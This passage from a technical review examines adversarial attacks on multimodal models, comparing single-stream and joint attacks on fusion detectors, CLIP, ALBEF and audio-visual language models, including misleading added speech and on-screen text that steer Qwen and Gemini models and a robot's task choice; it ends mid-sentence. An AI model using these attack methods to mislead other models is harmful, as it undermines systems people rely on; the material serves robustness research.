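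In their *Supplementary Materials*, Yang, Lin and colleagues repeated the kitchen test with a less informed attacker, which knew neither how the model combines its streams nor what the two unattacked streams contained. They trained a separate classifier on one stream's features, attacked that classifier, and gave the altered stream to the full model with the two clean ones. The standard model's accuracy still fell from 30.2% to between 0.1% and 0.4%.

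The attacker had one big advantage because the separate classifier used the pretrained feature extractor for the attacked stream. This makes the test grey-box rather than black-box.

The odd-one-out model kept 24.5 to 27.1% accuracy under the transfer attack. The older robust methods kept nearly as much, 21.1 to 26.3%, but their accuracy fell to between 6.2 and 14.3% when the attacker knew the whole model. A developer who ran only the transfer attack would see little difference between the defences.

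With ordinary adversarial training on MOSI, the model scored 61.2% on clean inputs but 69.9 to 74.4% under attack. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so accuracy under the worst attack can't be higher than clean accuracy. The scores under attack are therefore little evidence of robustness, though they are slightly better than the odd-one-out model's. PGD computes each perturbation from the correct answer, and the model may have learned to infer the answer from the perturbation.

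### Whether fusion helps

Yang and colleagues found that on the kitchen videos and KITTI, a three-stream model with one stream attacked did not do significantly better than a one-stream model under the same attack. Wang and colleagues found the opposite in their 2020 study of camera and LiDAR. When they attacked one sensor, detectors that fused both sensors scored higher than a detector that had only the attacked one. They had built four detectors from the same base and trained them on driving scenes from Waymo. The fusion detectors also scored higher on clean data, with a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.361 for early fusion and 0.350 for late fusion, compared with 0.322 for the camera-only detector and 0.238 for the LiDAR-only one.

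Attack strength probably explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a clean camera and a clean LiDAR each add 2 points to the score for "car", and the model reports a car while the total is above zero. The attacker can remove 1 point for each brightness level of change allowed in the camera image. A camera-only model then fails at 2 levels and a fusion model at 4, so fusion helps at 3 levels, but both models fail at 16. Wang and colleagues trained against changes of 2 levels and noted that all their models did very badly under much stronger attacks on the whole image. Yang and colleagues used a budget of 16 levels on KITTI.

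The LiDAR attacks also differed. Yang and colleagues changed the values in the depth map directly. Wang and colleagues moved the laser points, by up to 0.3 metres in training, and then rebuilt the depth map, which smoothed out part of the change. When Wang and colleagues attacked AVOD, a detector that uses a bird's-eye map and keeps each point's shift intact, its LiDAR stream was even more vulnerable than its camera stream.

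The two groups also trained their detectors differently. Wang and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, because a model pretrained on images might ignore the LiDAR. Yang and colleagues trained a full detector for each stream and then trained only the fusion layer, so each stream gave that layer strong evidence of its own. Part of the advantage that Wang and colleagues measured came from their fusion detectors being more accurate even on clean data. Neither group tried the other's set-up, so it is hard to say how much each difference matters.

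The two groups also disagree about where to combine the streams. Wang and colleagues found early fusion more robust than late fusion under attacks on the whole image, and about equal under the other attacks. Yang and colleagues treated the frames of a video as separate streams and attacked one of five. Early fusion fell from 70.9% to 22.5%, and late fusion only from 73.5% to 67.0%. They attribute this to early fusion letting the altered input affect how the model processes the clean ones. The late-fusion result shows that fusion can help a lot when several clean inputs have nearly the same content. With only two frames, one of them attacked, late fusion fell to 46.9%.

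### Training against one stream can weaken another

Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial training on one sensor at a time. Training the early-fusion detector against attacks on the whole camera image lowered its clean mAP from 0.361 to 0.200. It also made the detector less robust to camera attacks, except very strong ones, and much less robust to LiDAR attacks. Training against LiDAR attacks usually made the detectors less robust to camera attacks, but to a lesser degree.

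Kim and Ghosh's linear model suggests one reason for the effect on the other sensor. If training moves the weight on shared information from the camera to the LiDAR, losing the camera does less harm, but losing the LiDAR does more. This doesn't explain why robustness to camera attacks also fell. Wang and colleagues attribute that to a kind of overfitting that makes the model's predictions too conservative, with far too large a box around each car.

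Training on both sensors together was slightly better. It made the early-fusion detector somewhat more robust to attacks on the whole image or the whole point cloud than the detector without this training, but still less robust to LiDAR attacks confined to the boxes around cars. Training against attacks confined to those boxes gave better results in almost every test, even against attacks on the whole input. The Waymo test set had only 202 images, so small differences between the detectors may not mean much.

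### An attacker who chooses the stream for each input

Yang and colleagues report accuracy separately for each attacked stream, so their figures don't cover the attacker who picks the most damaging stream for each input. Against that attacker, the defended model gets a clip right only if it survives all three attacks:

per-input accuracy = P(correct under every attack i)

On MOSI, the defended model's accuracy was 73.18% with the sound attacked, 69.94% with the video attacked and 66.13% with the text attacked. These published figures allow a per-input accuracy (the share of clips the model gets right under all three attacks) anywhere from 9.25% to 66.13%. It is 66.13% if every clip that fails under the sound or video attack also fails under the text attack. It is 9.25% if no clip fails under more than one attack, because the three error rates of 26.82%, 30.06% and 33.87% then add up to 90.75%.

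The clean accuracy narrows this range. The defended model gets 17.97% of clips wrong before any attack, and an attacker can keep those errors by changing nothing. If those clips stay wrong in all three tests, the attacks break 8.85, 12.09 and 15.90 percentage points of the 82.03% that the model gets right when clean, or at most 36.84 altogether. The model then still gets at least 45.2% of clips right. That is below what guessing would give, so the published results can't show whether the defended model is any use against this attacker.

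The same calculation for the kitchen videos gives a range from 16.8% down to zero. It doesn't work for KITTI, because average precision is not a share of inputs.

Testers could replace these bounds with an exact figure by counting the inputs on which every attack failed, since they have already run every attack on every input. This is rarely possible in published work. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* points out that most attacks either choose one modality in advance or perturb all of them alike.

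### One attacked stream is not one attacked sensor

As on KITTI, two of the three streams in the kitchen task come from cameras. Software computes the motion frames from the video as optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. Yang and colleagues held the motion frames fixed when they attacked the video, and held the stereo depth map fixed when they attacked the colour image. That fits an attacker who gets into the system after it has computed the motion or the depth. An attacker who altered the video before that point would change two of the three streams.

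The effect of an attack depends on how well a model can perform with the streams that remain clean. An attacker who controls the kitchen video leaves only the sound clean, and a model that uses sound alone gets 12.1% of actions right, compared with 30.2% for all three streams. An attacker who controls KITTI's cameras leaves the LiDAR depth map, which on its own still gives an average precision of 87.0 for cars. However, the odd-one-out model couldn't rely on the depth map alone, because none of its fusion operations leaves out two streams.

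In another respect, the test gives the attacker too much freedom. It allows any change of up to 16/256 in the stereo depth map, but the depth software might not produce the altered map from any small change to the camera images. A single-stream result is therefore not just a weaker version of a single-sensor result.

### Tests since 2025

Many developers of fusion models still use the 2019 design, which adds random noise to one stream. *MER-DG* (2026) adds noise to either the video or the sound features of the same kitchen data that Yang and colleagues attacked, and *Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026) corrupts one modality at a time in several ways. These tests show how well a model works with a faulty sensor, not how well it withstands an attacker. In the second study, partly corrupted data from one type of radio sensor could do more harm than no data from it at all.

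*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tests five models under blur and lens distortion of the camera image, or under false, missing or misplaced radar points. It does not optimise these changes against the models. Strong blur increased one model's average depth error from 2.04 to 10.5, while a 200% error in the distances of radar points increased it only to 2.31.

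The two object detectors in the study seem to hold up better, but this may be because the study altered only the front camera, and the cars that recorded the data had six. Under the strongest blurs, both detectors level off at about 75% of their clean mAP (0.27 instead of 0.36 for one, and 0.35 instead of 0.47 for the other). Two different detectors could level off at the same percentage if the blur made the front view useless and left the other five views intact.

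The radar results also need care, because these models rely mainly on the camera and discard many radar points that don't match it, so they lose little when the radar is wrong. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' early-fusion detector was extremely robust to LiDAR attacks on KITTI, apparently because it made little use of the LiDAR. A model can be robust to an attack on one stream because it ignores that stream, but such a model will be of little help when the other stream fails.

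Results can also vary between attacks on the same stream, so a single figure for "LiDAR robustness" can hide differences. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated a roadside attacker who uses laser pulses to add a false car to the LiDAR data or erase a real one. They tested nine detectors, one of which also uses a camera, and left the camera images clean. Detectors that coped better with erased cars tended to be more easily fooled by false ones, and those with the best clean scores were often among the most easily fooled. Zhang and colleagues traced this to a common training method that pastes recorded objects into new scenes.

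An attacker may not need to change any values in the stream. In their survey, Li and colleagues describe DejaVu, a 2025 attack that delays one sensor so its data no longer matches the other's. Delaying the LiDAR by one frame lowered a fusion detector's mAP by 88.5%. Every laser point in the delayed frame is genuine, so a test that only moves points within a set distance would not include this attack.

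## What changes when every stream is attacked

An optimal attack on every stream does at least as much damage as the worst attack on one stream, because single-stream attacks are a subset of joint attacks. The size of the difference varies, with measured gaps ranging from zero to more than 30 percentage points.

Two baselines help interpret these gaps. Suppose a model gets 80% of clips right when clean, 60% with the sound attacked and 50% with the video attacked. The first baseline adds the two drops, 20 and 30 points, which gives 30% accuracy under both attacks. The second assumes the attacks act independently. The sound attack leaves 60/80 of the right answers and the video attack leaves 50/80, so accuracy under both would be 80% × 60/80 × 50/80 = 37.5%.

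A result below 30% would mean that the model gets some clips right under each attack alone but wrong under both together. A result above 30% is harder to interpret, because both attacks may cause errors on the same clips, or the model's accuracy may already have been too low to fall much further.

### Altered images and altered text

CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, has one encoder for images and one for text, trained to give matching pairs similar features. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with a sentence for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and picking the closest. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024) attacked both the image and the text. They perturbed the image with 100 steps of PGD under an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. In the text, they replaced one token, usually in the class name, to move the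 sentence's features as far as possible from their original position.

They compared the original CLIP with three fine-tuned versions. One was trained on clean data only. TeCoA, an earlier method, trains on altered images paired with clean text. MMCoA, their own method, trains on those pairs and also on altered text paired with clean images. These are the accuracies (%) on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes:

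| Model | Clean | Image attacked | Text attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.2 | 0.8 | 13.7 | 1.8 |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 64.6 | 3.9 | 17.6 | 3.5 |
| TeCoA | 63.3 | 41.5 | 15.8 | 12.0 |
| MMCoA | 67.8 | 46.6 | 41.3 | 30.0 |

TeCoA never trains on altered text, and under the text attack it does little better than the original CLIP. Its robustness to altered images therefore helps little against an attacker who can change both inputs.

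Zhou and colleagues also trained CLIP with each half of MMCoA alone. When they trained on only the altered images, accuracy on ImageNet was 32.6% under the image attack, 13.4% under the text attack and 9.9% under both. When they trained on only the altered text, the figures were 3.1%, 50.8% and 8.0%. Each half protects its own input, and the joint attack succeeds through the other. Compared with training on altered text alone, training on both halves lowers accuracy under the text attack from 50.8% to 41.3% but adds image robustness. The image half is nearly the same method as TeCoA, but TeCoA scored 41.5% under the image attack and the image half scored 32.6%, so the training settings probably matter too.

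On ImageNet, attacking image and text together lowers accuracy by less than the sum of the two separate drops. MMCoA loses 21.2 points to the image attack and 26.5 to the text attack, a total of 47.7, but only 37.8 to both together. Treating the attacks as independent, by multiplying the fractions of accuracy kept under each, fits much better. It predicts a joint accuracy of 28.4% for MMCoA and 10.4% for TeCoA, against measured values of 30.0% and 12.0%. On the study's three smaller image collections, it also predicts both models' joint accuracy to within about two points.

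The way the attack was built may explain this. PGD altered the image against the clean sentences, and the word replacement ignored the image, so neither perturbation was designed to exploit the other. This is a joint attack but not a coordinated one, and on the original CLIP it even did slightly less damage than the image attack alone. (MMCoA also beat TeCoA under Co-Attack, in which the image perturbation does depend on the altered text.)

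Another weakness of the text attack is that it can change the correct answer. If replacing a token turns "dog" into the name of another animal, the model is right to choose a different class. Some of the damage that Zhou and colleagues measured under this attack may therefore not be a failure of the model. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) changed single characters instead, because token replacements often change what a sentence means. They cite Hou and colleagues, who found that 56.5% of their own token-level attacks changed the meaning.

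Abad Rocamora and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder so that an altered sentence keeps nearly the same features as the clean one. During training, their attack puts a space at each of 50 random positions in the sentence and keeps the most damaging position. It then tries 50 random characters there. They combined the result with an image encoder that had been hardened in a similar way, and tested every combination on one version of CLIP:

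| Hardened encoder | ImageNet accuracy (%), image changed by up to 2/255 | News-topic accuracy (%), one character changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 44.7 |
| Image only | 47.6 | 44.5 |
| Text only | 0.0 | 60.1 |
| Both | 46.0 | 63.2 |

Hardening one encoder gives the other input almost no protection, as in the MMCoA experiments. But this result comes from two single-source tests on different tasks, and the attacker never changes both inputs to the same decision. The two encoders were also trained separately, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that jointly optimised perturbations might still succeed.

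CLIP classifies images by comparing them with text, so a change to the text encoder can harm image classification even when the two encoders are trained separately. When the attack used in training could make any one-character change, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. Forbidding changes that create a new English word avoided most of this loss.

Robustness to joint attacks may also not carry over to new data. Zhou and colleagues trained both methods on ImageNet and tested them on 14 other image collections. Under the joint attack, MMCoA averaged 21.9% and TeCoA 20.5%, a much smaller difference than on ImageNet.

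### Sound and video

The joint effect is often larger in models that classify video clips by picture and sound. The table shows scores on four collections of clips. The scores are accuracy (%), except on AudioSet, where they are mean average precision × 100 over 527 kinds of sound.

| Study and data | Clean | Sound attacked | Video attacked | Both attacked | Sum of separate falls | Fall with both |
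|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Xu, MIT-MUSIC | 88.5 | 51.9 | 45.2 | 15.4 | 79.8 | 73.1 |
| Same, Kinetics-Sounds | 72.4 | 36.4 | 26.4 | 8.1 | 82.1 | 64.3 |
| Same, AVE | 70.4 | 40.6 | 24.9 | 8.7 | 75.4 | 61.7 |
| Li, Qu and colleagues, AudioSet | 42.7 | 31.0 | 33.9 | 18.2 | 20.5 | 24.5 |
| Same, Kinetics-Sounds | 86.5 | 85.6 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 80.8 | 81.5 |

Tian and Xu's results in this table come from a one-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 in each stream. (Their ten-step attacks left too little accuracy to show the joint effect clearly.) In all three of their tests, the joint attack lowered accuracy by less than the sum of the falls from attacking each stream alone. On Kinetics-Sounds and AVE, the joint fall could not have exceeded that sum, because the sum is greater than the model's clean accuracy.

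If the two attacks acted independently, accuracy under the joint attack would be 26.5%, 13.2% and 14.3%, but the measured accuracies are far lower. The one-step attack computes each stream's perturbation from the clean clip, so the joint attack applies the same two perturbations at once, and the extra damage must come from how the model combines them. As in the earlier worked example with three streams, a clip can have enough margin to survive either attack alone but not both together.

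*On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2022) used 20 steps of PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. On AudioSet, attacking both streams did more damage than the two single-stream attacks added together. It is unclear from the formulas whether the joint attacker had a full budget for each stream or one budget for both, because the constraint is written separately for each stream but the update step projects the two perturbations together. If the streams shared a budget, the result is more striking, because on a linear model an attacker with one ℓ2 budget for both streams always does less damage than the sum of two full-budget single-stream attacks.

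On Kinetics-Sounds, Li and colleagues found almost no effect from attacking the sound, while Tian and Xu found that it halved accuracy. One likely reason is that Tian and Xu's model relied more on sound, because it received six seconds of audio but only one video frame, whereas Li and colleagues' model analysed motion across frames. The attacks also differed in norm and in the form of the sound they altered, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. Still, the same dataset can give a large joint effect in one model and almost none in another.

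A second stream may offer no protection once the attacker controls it too. On MIT-MUSIC, Tian and Xu's two-stream model kept 15.4% accuracy with both streams attacked, compared with 11.5% for a video-only model under the same kind of attack. The two-stream model did worse than the video-only model on Kinetics-Sounds (8.1% against 18.7%) and AVE (8.7% against 17.7%). On AudioSet, it scored 18.2 under the joint attack, almost the same as a sound-only model with its sound attacked (18.3).

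These attacks only raise the model's loss. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a coordinated attack on sound and video that also pushes a clip's sound and video features apart. The attack concentrates on features that stay the same throughout the clip, since different models are more likely to share them.

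Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on eight Kinetics-Sounds models, building the perturbations on one model and trying them on all eight. The full attack succeeded on 95.2% of clips. A plain one-step attack on both streams succeeded on 31.7% against the seven models it had not been built on. They then used their small classifiers to build 100 altered clips for VideoLLaMA2, a language model that takes video and sound. Their attack succeeded on 74 clips, and the best older method on 41. Testing with a weak joint attack can therefore greatly understate what an attacker with access to both streams could do.

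Zhang and colleagues don't report single-source versions of this attack, so its joint effect can't be compared with the sum of the separate effects. In their closest comparison, they blanked out up to 30% of each clip, without any optimisation. Blanking the sound and picture at the same moments did more harm than blanking them at different moments. When the gaps fall at different times, the model can use whichever stream remains.

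### Misleading speech and on-screen text

An attacker can also openly give a model the wrong answer. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added synthetic speech to a video's soundtrack, text to its frames, or both. For a video of a cat, the added speech might be "This is an object of horse". The attack succeeds only if the model gives the attacker's answer.

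This attack has no norm budget and needs no access to the model's weights. Chen and Ghadiyaram did not try to hide the added voice in their main tests, and listeners in a small study always noticed it at the volume used there. The table gives attack success rates (%) on MMA-Bench, which has separate questions about what is visible and what is audible. In the last two columns, the speech and the text each favor a different wrong answer.

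| Model | Question about | Speech only | Text only | Both, same answer | Conflict: speech's answer | Conflict: text's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | picture | 24.3 | 50.3 | 83.1 | 20.5 | 57.6 |
| | sound | 34.9 | 46.2 | 83.4 | 21.2 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | picture | 2.4 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| | sound | 6.2 | 10.2 | 19.9 | 6.9 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | picture | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
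| | sound | 6.7 | 12.2 | 17.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | picture | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| | sound | 1.7 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open-weight model, the joint effect of attacking speech and text on picture questions is 83.1%, greater than the 74.6% sum of the separate effects. If all three tests used the same wrong answers, the model gave the attacker's answer to at least 8.5% of the questions only when speech and text agreed. The joint effect also exceeds the sum on Qwen's sound questions, on both kinds of question for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and on sound questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is smaller than the sum for Gemini 3.7 Flash. On Gemini 3.1 Pro's picture questions, attacking text alone was 0.3 points more effective than attacking both.

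When the two messages conflict, neither reliably determines the answer. Qwen follows the text more often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro follows the speech more often on sound questions. Chen and Ghadiyaram conclude that conflicting messages weaken the attack, which is true for an attacker who wants one particular answer but much less so for one who accepts any wrong answer. On picture questions, Qwen's accuracy fell by 56.1 points when the messages conflicted and by 60.3 when they agreed. Speech alone lowered it by 12.9 points and text alone by 35.2, so even conflicting messages reduced accuracy by more than the two separate attacks combined. On sound questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell more with conflicting messages (8.4 points) than with matching ones (5.2).

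The Gemini models can still be vulnerable to such attacks, despite the low success rates against them. On WorldSense, a multiple-choice test about videos, speech alone raised the share of attacker-chosen answers from 9.5% to 43.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 10.0% to 32.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen and Ghadiyaram report no combined attack on that test.

One experiment tested a combined attack on a robot's choice of task. Qwen received two camera images and a spoken instruction, and chose one of ten tasks. Extra speech naming a different task made it choose the attacker's task in 50 of 200 trials. Adding matching text to one camera image raised this to 140. Unrelated speech and text had no effect, so the attack did not work merely by confusing the model. The experiment did not test text alone, so it cannot show whether the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects. No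 robot carried out the chosen tasks.

### Whether the ranking of defences changes

A test that attacks only one stream can rank two defences in the wrong order for an attacker who controls both streams. Under the image attack, TeCoA is slightly ahead of MMCoA on CIFAR-10 (85.1% to 84.6%) and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes (60.7% to 59.5%). Under the joint attack, MMCoA leads by 5.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 on CIFAR-100. A text-only attack would rank ordinary fine-tuning above TeCoA on all four image collections, but TeCoA is far ahead on all of them under the joint attack.

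Testing each stream separately and taking the worse result corrects most of these errors, though not the one on CIFAR-10. The defences that Tian and Xu compared are a harder case. MaxSim trains a model to give the sound and picture of the same clip similar features. The memory defence rebuilds an altered clip's features from stored features of clean clips. PCL, originally designed for images, pulls together the features of examples in the same class. Tian and Xu's full defence combines the memory with the opposite of MaxSim, pushing the sound and picture features apart. These are the accuracies (%) under their one-step attack:

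| Defence | MIT-MUSIC: sound | MIT-MUSIC: video | MIT-MUSIC: both | AVE: sound | AVE: video | AVE: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 45.2 | 15.4 | 40.6 | 24.9 | 8.7 |
| MaxSim | 52.9 | 45.2 | 31.7 | 35.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 |
| Memory | 53.9 | 50.0 | 20.2 | 44.8 | 28.1 | 11.0 |
| PCL | 81.7 | 37.5 | 36.5 | 61.7 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| Full defence | 73.1 | 53.9 | 42.3 | 58.2 | 29.4 | 26.6 |

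The memory defence beats MaxSim in all four single-source tests but loses to it in both joint tests. No way of combining the single-source scores could have predicted this. If the two attacks succeeded independently of each other, the memory defence would score about 30% on MIT-MUSIC and MaxSim about 27%. The memory defence scores well below its figure and MaxSim scores above its own, which suggests that the two attacks tend to break the same clips with MaxSim, though it is unclear why. MIT-MUSIC has only 104 test clips, but the same reversal on AVE makes chance a less likely explanation.

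PCL's results on AVE show a different problem. Its accuracy under the worst single-source attack is lower than the undefended model's (17.9% against 24.9%), but its accuracy under joint attack is twice as high. The model with PCL relies almost entirely on the picture, so attacking the sound as well doesn't reduce its accuracy further. This reliance lowers its clean accuracy to 61.9%, compared with 70.4% for the undefended model and 65.2% for a model that only ever receives the picture.

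Tian and Xu therefore score a defence by adding its clean accuracy to its average accuracy under the three attacks, then subtracting the same total for the undefended model. PCL scores −0.7 on AVE because its clean accuracy falls by more than its average accuracy under attack rises. The measure penalises models that ignore a stream, but two of the three attacks in the average are single-source, so a defence can still score well despite low accuracy under the joint attack.

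The ranking also depends on the strength of the attack. Against a ten-step attack on Kinetics-Sounds, the full defence leads MaxSim by 27 points when the attack alters only the sound. But under the joint attack, MaxSim keeps 13.9% accuracy and the full defence keeps 10.0%.

The choice of fusion method can matter as much as a defence. On MIT-MUSIC, a model that adds the sound and picture features and one that concatenates them both score 45.2% when only the video is attacked. When both streams are attacked, the additive model scores 3.9% and the concatenating model 15.4%. Part of this difference also appears when only the sound is attacked, with scores of 35.6% and 51.9%. Tian and Xu suggest that mixing the two streams more makes a model more vulnerable to joint attacks.

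Other studies test their defences under only one kind of attack. On AudioSet, Li and colleagues compared adversarial training with mix-up, which trains a model on blends of two clips and their labels. Under the joint attack, mix-up scored 23.4, adversarial training 19.9 and the undefended model 18.2. Li and colleagues give no single-source results for either defence. Chen and Ghadiyaram fine-tuned Qwen on videos with misleading speech, which lowered the success rate of the speech attack on WorldSense from 60.6% to 52.0%, but they did not test the fine-tuned model against speech and on-screen text together.

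## Why a joint attack can look weaker than a single one

An all-source attacker can always choose to perturb just one stream. If a joint attack does less damage than an attack on one stream, it failed to find the worst perturbation, and the model is less robust than the joint result suggests.

The CLIP tests by Zhou and colleagues contain eight such results. They ran six versions of CLIP on four image collections, which gives 24 comparisons between the image attack and the joint attack. In these eight, accuracy (%) was higher when the attacker altered the text as well:

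| Version of CLIP | Images | Image attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | CIFAR-10 | 9.32 | 11.65 |
| | TinyImageNet | 1.93 | 2.18 |
| | ImageNet | 0.79 | 1.80 |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | CIFAR-10 | 63.93 | 64.39 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 6.53 | 7.74 |
| Trained on altered text only | CIFAR-100 | 9.90 | 10.62 |
| | TinyImageNet | 0.92 | 1.72 |
| | ImageNet | 3.14 | 8.01 |

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so on the original CLIP the joint attack failed on at least 233 pictures where the image attack had succeeded. An attacker with access to both inputs could have left the text unchanged for those pictures. The original CLIP's accuracy against an all-source adversary is therefore at most 9.32% on CIFAR-10 and 0.79% on ImageNet.

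All eight results come from the three versions that never trained on altered images. None of the other three versions' 12 comparisons is out of order. A likely reason is that the image attack leaves the first group with very few correct answers to lose. Suppose the text attack corrects 4% of the answers that the image attack made wrong, and makes 15% of the remaining correct answers wrong. The original CLIP on CIFAR-10 would then gain 3.6 points and lose 1.4, so its accuracy would rise. TeCoA, which keeps 85.06% under the image attack, would gain 0.6 points and lose 12.8. The text attack may also have corrected some answers in the other 16 comparisons, where a larger number of new errors would hide the gain.

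### How two perturbations cancel out

Zhou and colleagues made the image and text perturbations separately. This can go wrong, for example, in a model with one image feature and one text feature, both equal to 1 on a matching pair. The model outputs a match if the product of the two features is positive, and the attacker can move each feature by up to 1.5.

| Attack | Image feature | Text feature | Product | Model's answer |
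|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | match |
| Image only | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | no match |
| Text only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | no match |
| Both, made separately | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | match |
| Text first, then image against the altered text | 2.5 | −0.5 | −1.25 | no match |

Each perturbation works alone, but the two cancel out when combined. The attacker does much better by altering the text first and then moving the image feature in the opposite direction from the one used in the image-only attack.

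CLIP has hundreds of features and compares each image with many sentences, so two perturbations will rarely cancel this neatly. But if PGD has moved a picture of a cat just close enough to the sentence for "dog", and the text attack then moves that sentence, "dog" may no longer be the closest match.

### Co-Attack

Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, show a failure of this kind in ALBEF, a model that merges image and text features in a third encoder. The task was visual entailment, deciding whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Altering only the picture changed ALBEF's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", but altering both, each independently of the other, did not change the answer. They call this effect "1+1<1".

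Their explanation is geometric. Each perturbation moves the merged features some distance in some direction. If the two distances are a and b and the angle between the directions is β, the total movement is

√(a² + b² + 2ab cos β)

Two perturbations of length 1 together move the features by 1.41 when the angle between them is 90°, by 1 at 120° and by 0.52 at 150°. Past 120°, using both moves the features less than using one. If the text perturbation is a fifth as long as the image perturbation, the pair is weaker than the image perturbation alone at any angle above about 96°. Zhang and colleagues found that the angles between separately made perturbations ranged from 0° to 180°.

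Their remedy, Co-Attack, makes the second perturbation depend on the first:

1. Replace one token in the text, choosing the replacement that moves the merged features furthest while the image is clean.
2. Keep the altered text fixed.
3. Run a PGD-like attack on the image, with the altered text as the other input.

In the third step, the attack maximises

D(altered image and altered text, clean image and altered text) + α · D(altered image and altered text, clean image and clean text)

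where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of features are. The first term rewards movement caused by the image. The second rewards movement away from the original pair, so the attack gains nothing from an image perturbation that undoes the text perturbation. Zhang and colleagues set α to 3. Setting it to 0 weakened the attack, but any value from 1 to 5 worked about equally well. With Co-Attack, most of the angles were below 90°.

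The attack changes the text first because words can't change in small steps, so it is easier to pick a word and adapt the pixels to it than the reverse. For CLIP, which has no merging encoder, the third step pushes the altered image's features away from those of the clean image and the altered text. In this case the attacker wants a large angle between the two perturbations, because matching image and text features start close together.

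Separately made perturbations often work well on average. Zhang and colleagues attacked ALBEF on the task of finding the right caption for a photograph from the Flickr30K dataset. When the attack targeted the full set of features from each encoder, it succeeded 7.3% of the time by perturbing only the text, 59.2% by perturbing only the image and 66.4% by perturbing both. The joint rate is almost exactly the sum of the two single rates, so these averages don't reveal that perturbations can conflict on individual inputs.

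The conflict appears in results on visual entailment, where the separate joint attack succeeded less often than PGD on the image alone. On ALBEF, the image attack succeeded on 77.30% of inputs, the separate joint attack on 70.57% and Co-Attack on 79.27%. For TCL, which has the same architecture, the rates were 72.47%, 66.46% and 76.43%. Co-Attack beats the separate joint attack on ALBEF by 8.7 points but the image attack by only 2.0. The smaller figure is the better estimate of how much an attacker gains from access to the sentence.

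Even a joint attack that coordinates its perturbations can look weaker than a single-source one. Zhou and colleagues found that the original CLIP kept 39.72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Co-Attack, but only 9.32% under their image attack. MMCoA kept 87.96% under Co-Attack and 84.55% under the image attack. One likely reason is that the image attack directly raises the loss for the correct class, while Co-Attack pushes features apart, which can move an image a long way and still leave it closer to the right sentence than to any other.

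### VLAttack and Set-level Guidance Attack

VLAttack (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023), one of two attacks from that year that build on Co-Attack, assumes an attacker who has a public pretrained model but can only query the fine-tuned version. It first alters the image alone, then the text alone. If both fail, it goes through the altered sentences, starting with those closest in meaning to the original, and adjusts the already altered image further against each one. It stops as soon as the model's answer changes, so it can't do worse than its own image-only and text-only stages.

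Yin and colleagues compared attacks on 13 combinations of model and dataset. Their joint attack, VLAttack, had the highest success rate on all 13, but their image-only attack also beat Co-Attack, another joint attack, on all 13. On one visual reasoning test with the model BLIP, Co-Attack succeeded on 8.70% of inputs, the image-only attack on 27.16%, the text-only attack on 33.08% and VLAttack on 52.66%. A tester who had used only Co-Attack on that test would have concluded that BLIP was fairly robust to joint attacks.

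*Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) alters the text, then the image, then the text again. It also uses about five captions per image and five sizes of each image, so that the perturbation doesn't depend too closely on one pair. The table gives success rates (%) for finding the right caption on Flickr30K, with perturbations built on ALBEF. The attacks change at most one word per caption and each pixel value by at most 2/255.

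| Attack | On ALBEF | Transferred to CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 52.45 | 8.96 |
| Text only | 11.57 | 29.33 |
| Both, made separately | 65.69 | 31.17 |
| Co-Attack | 77.16 | 23.60 |
| Set-level Guidance Attack | 97.24 | 33.38 |

On ALBEF, every joint attack beats both single-source attacks. But when Lu and colleagues transferred the perturbations to CLIP, Co-Attack did worse than the text-only attack. They suggest that an image pushed away from one caption may move closer to another correct caption in CLIP. A black-box attacker can't check which perturbation works best on each input, so joint attacks are less certain to beat single-source ones in a transfer test. Still, an attacker who knew these averages would choose the text-only attack over Co-Attack.

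Coordination remains useful in newer attacks. In an ablation, *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that removing any one of joint optimisation, the image part or the text part weakened its attack.

### Gradients driven by different users

A joint attack can also have conflicting aims within a single objective. *Band Together* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) studied attacks on shopping recommenders that use a product's picture and description. The attacker wants one unpopular product to appear in as many users' top 50 as possible. The attacks perturbed the features computed from the picture and text, rather than the pixels and words.

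The attack's gradient for each stream is a sum over users. To find the users who drive it, they scored each user u in stream m as

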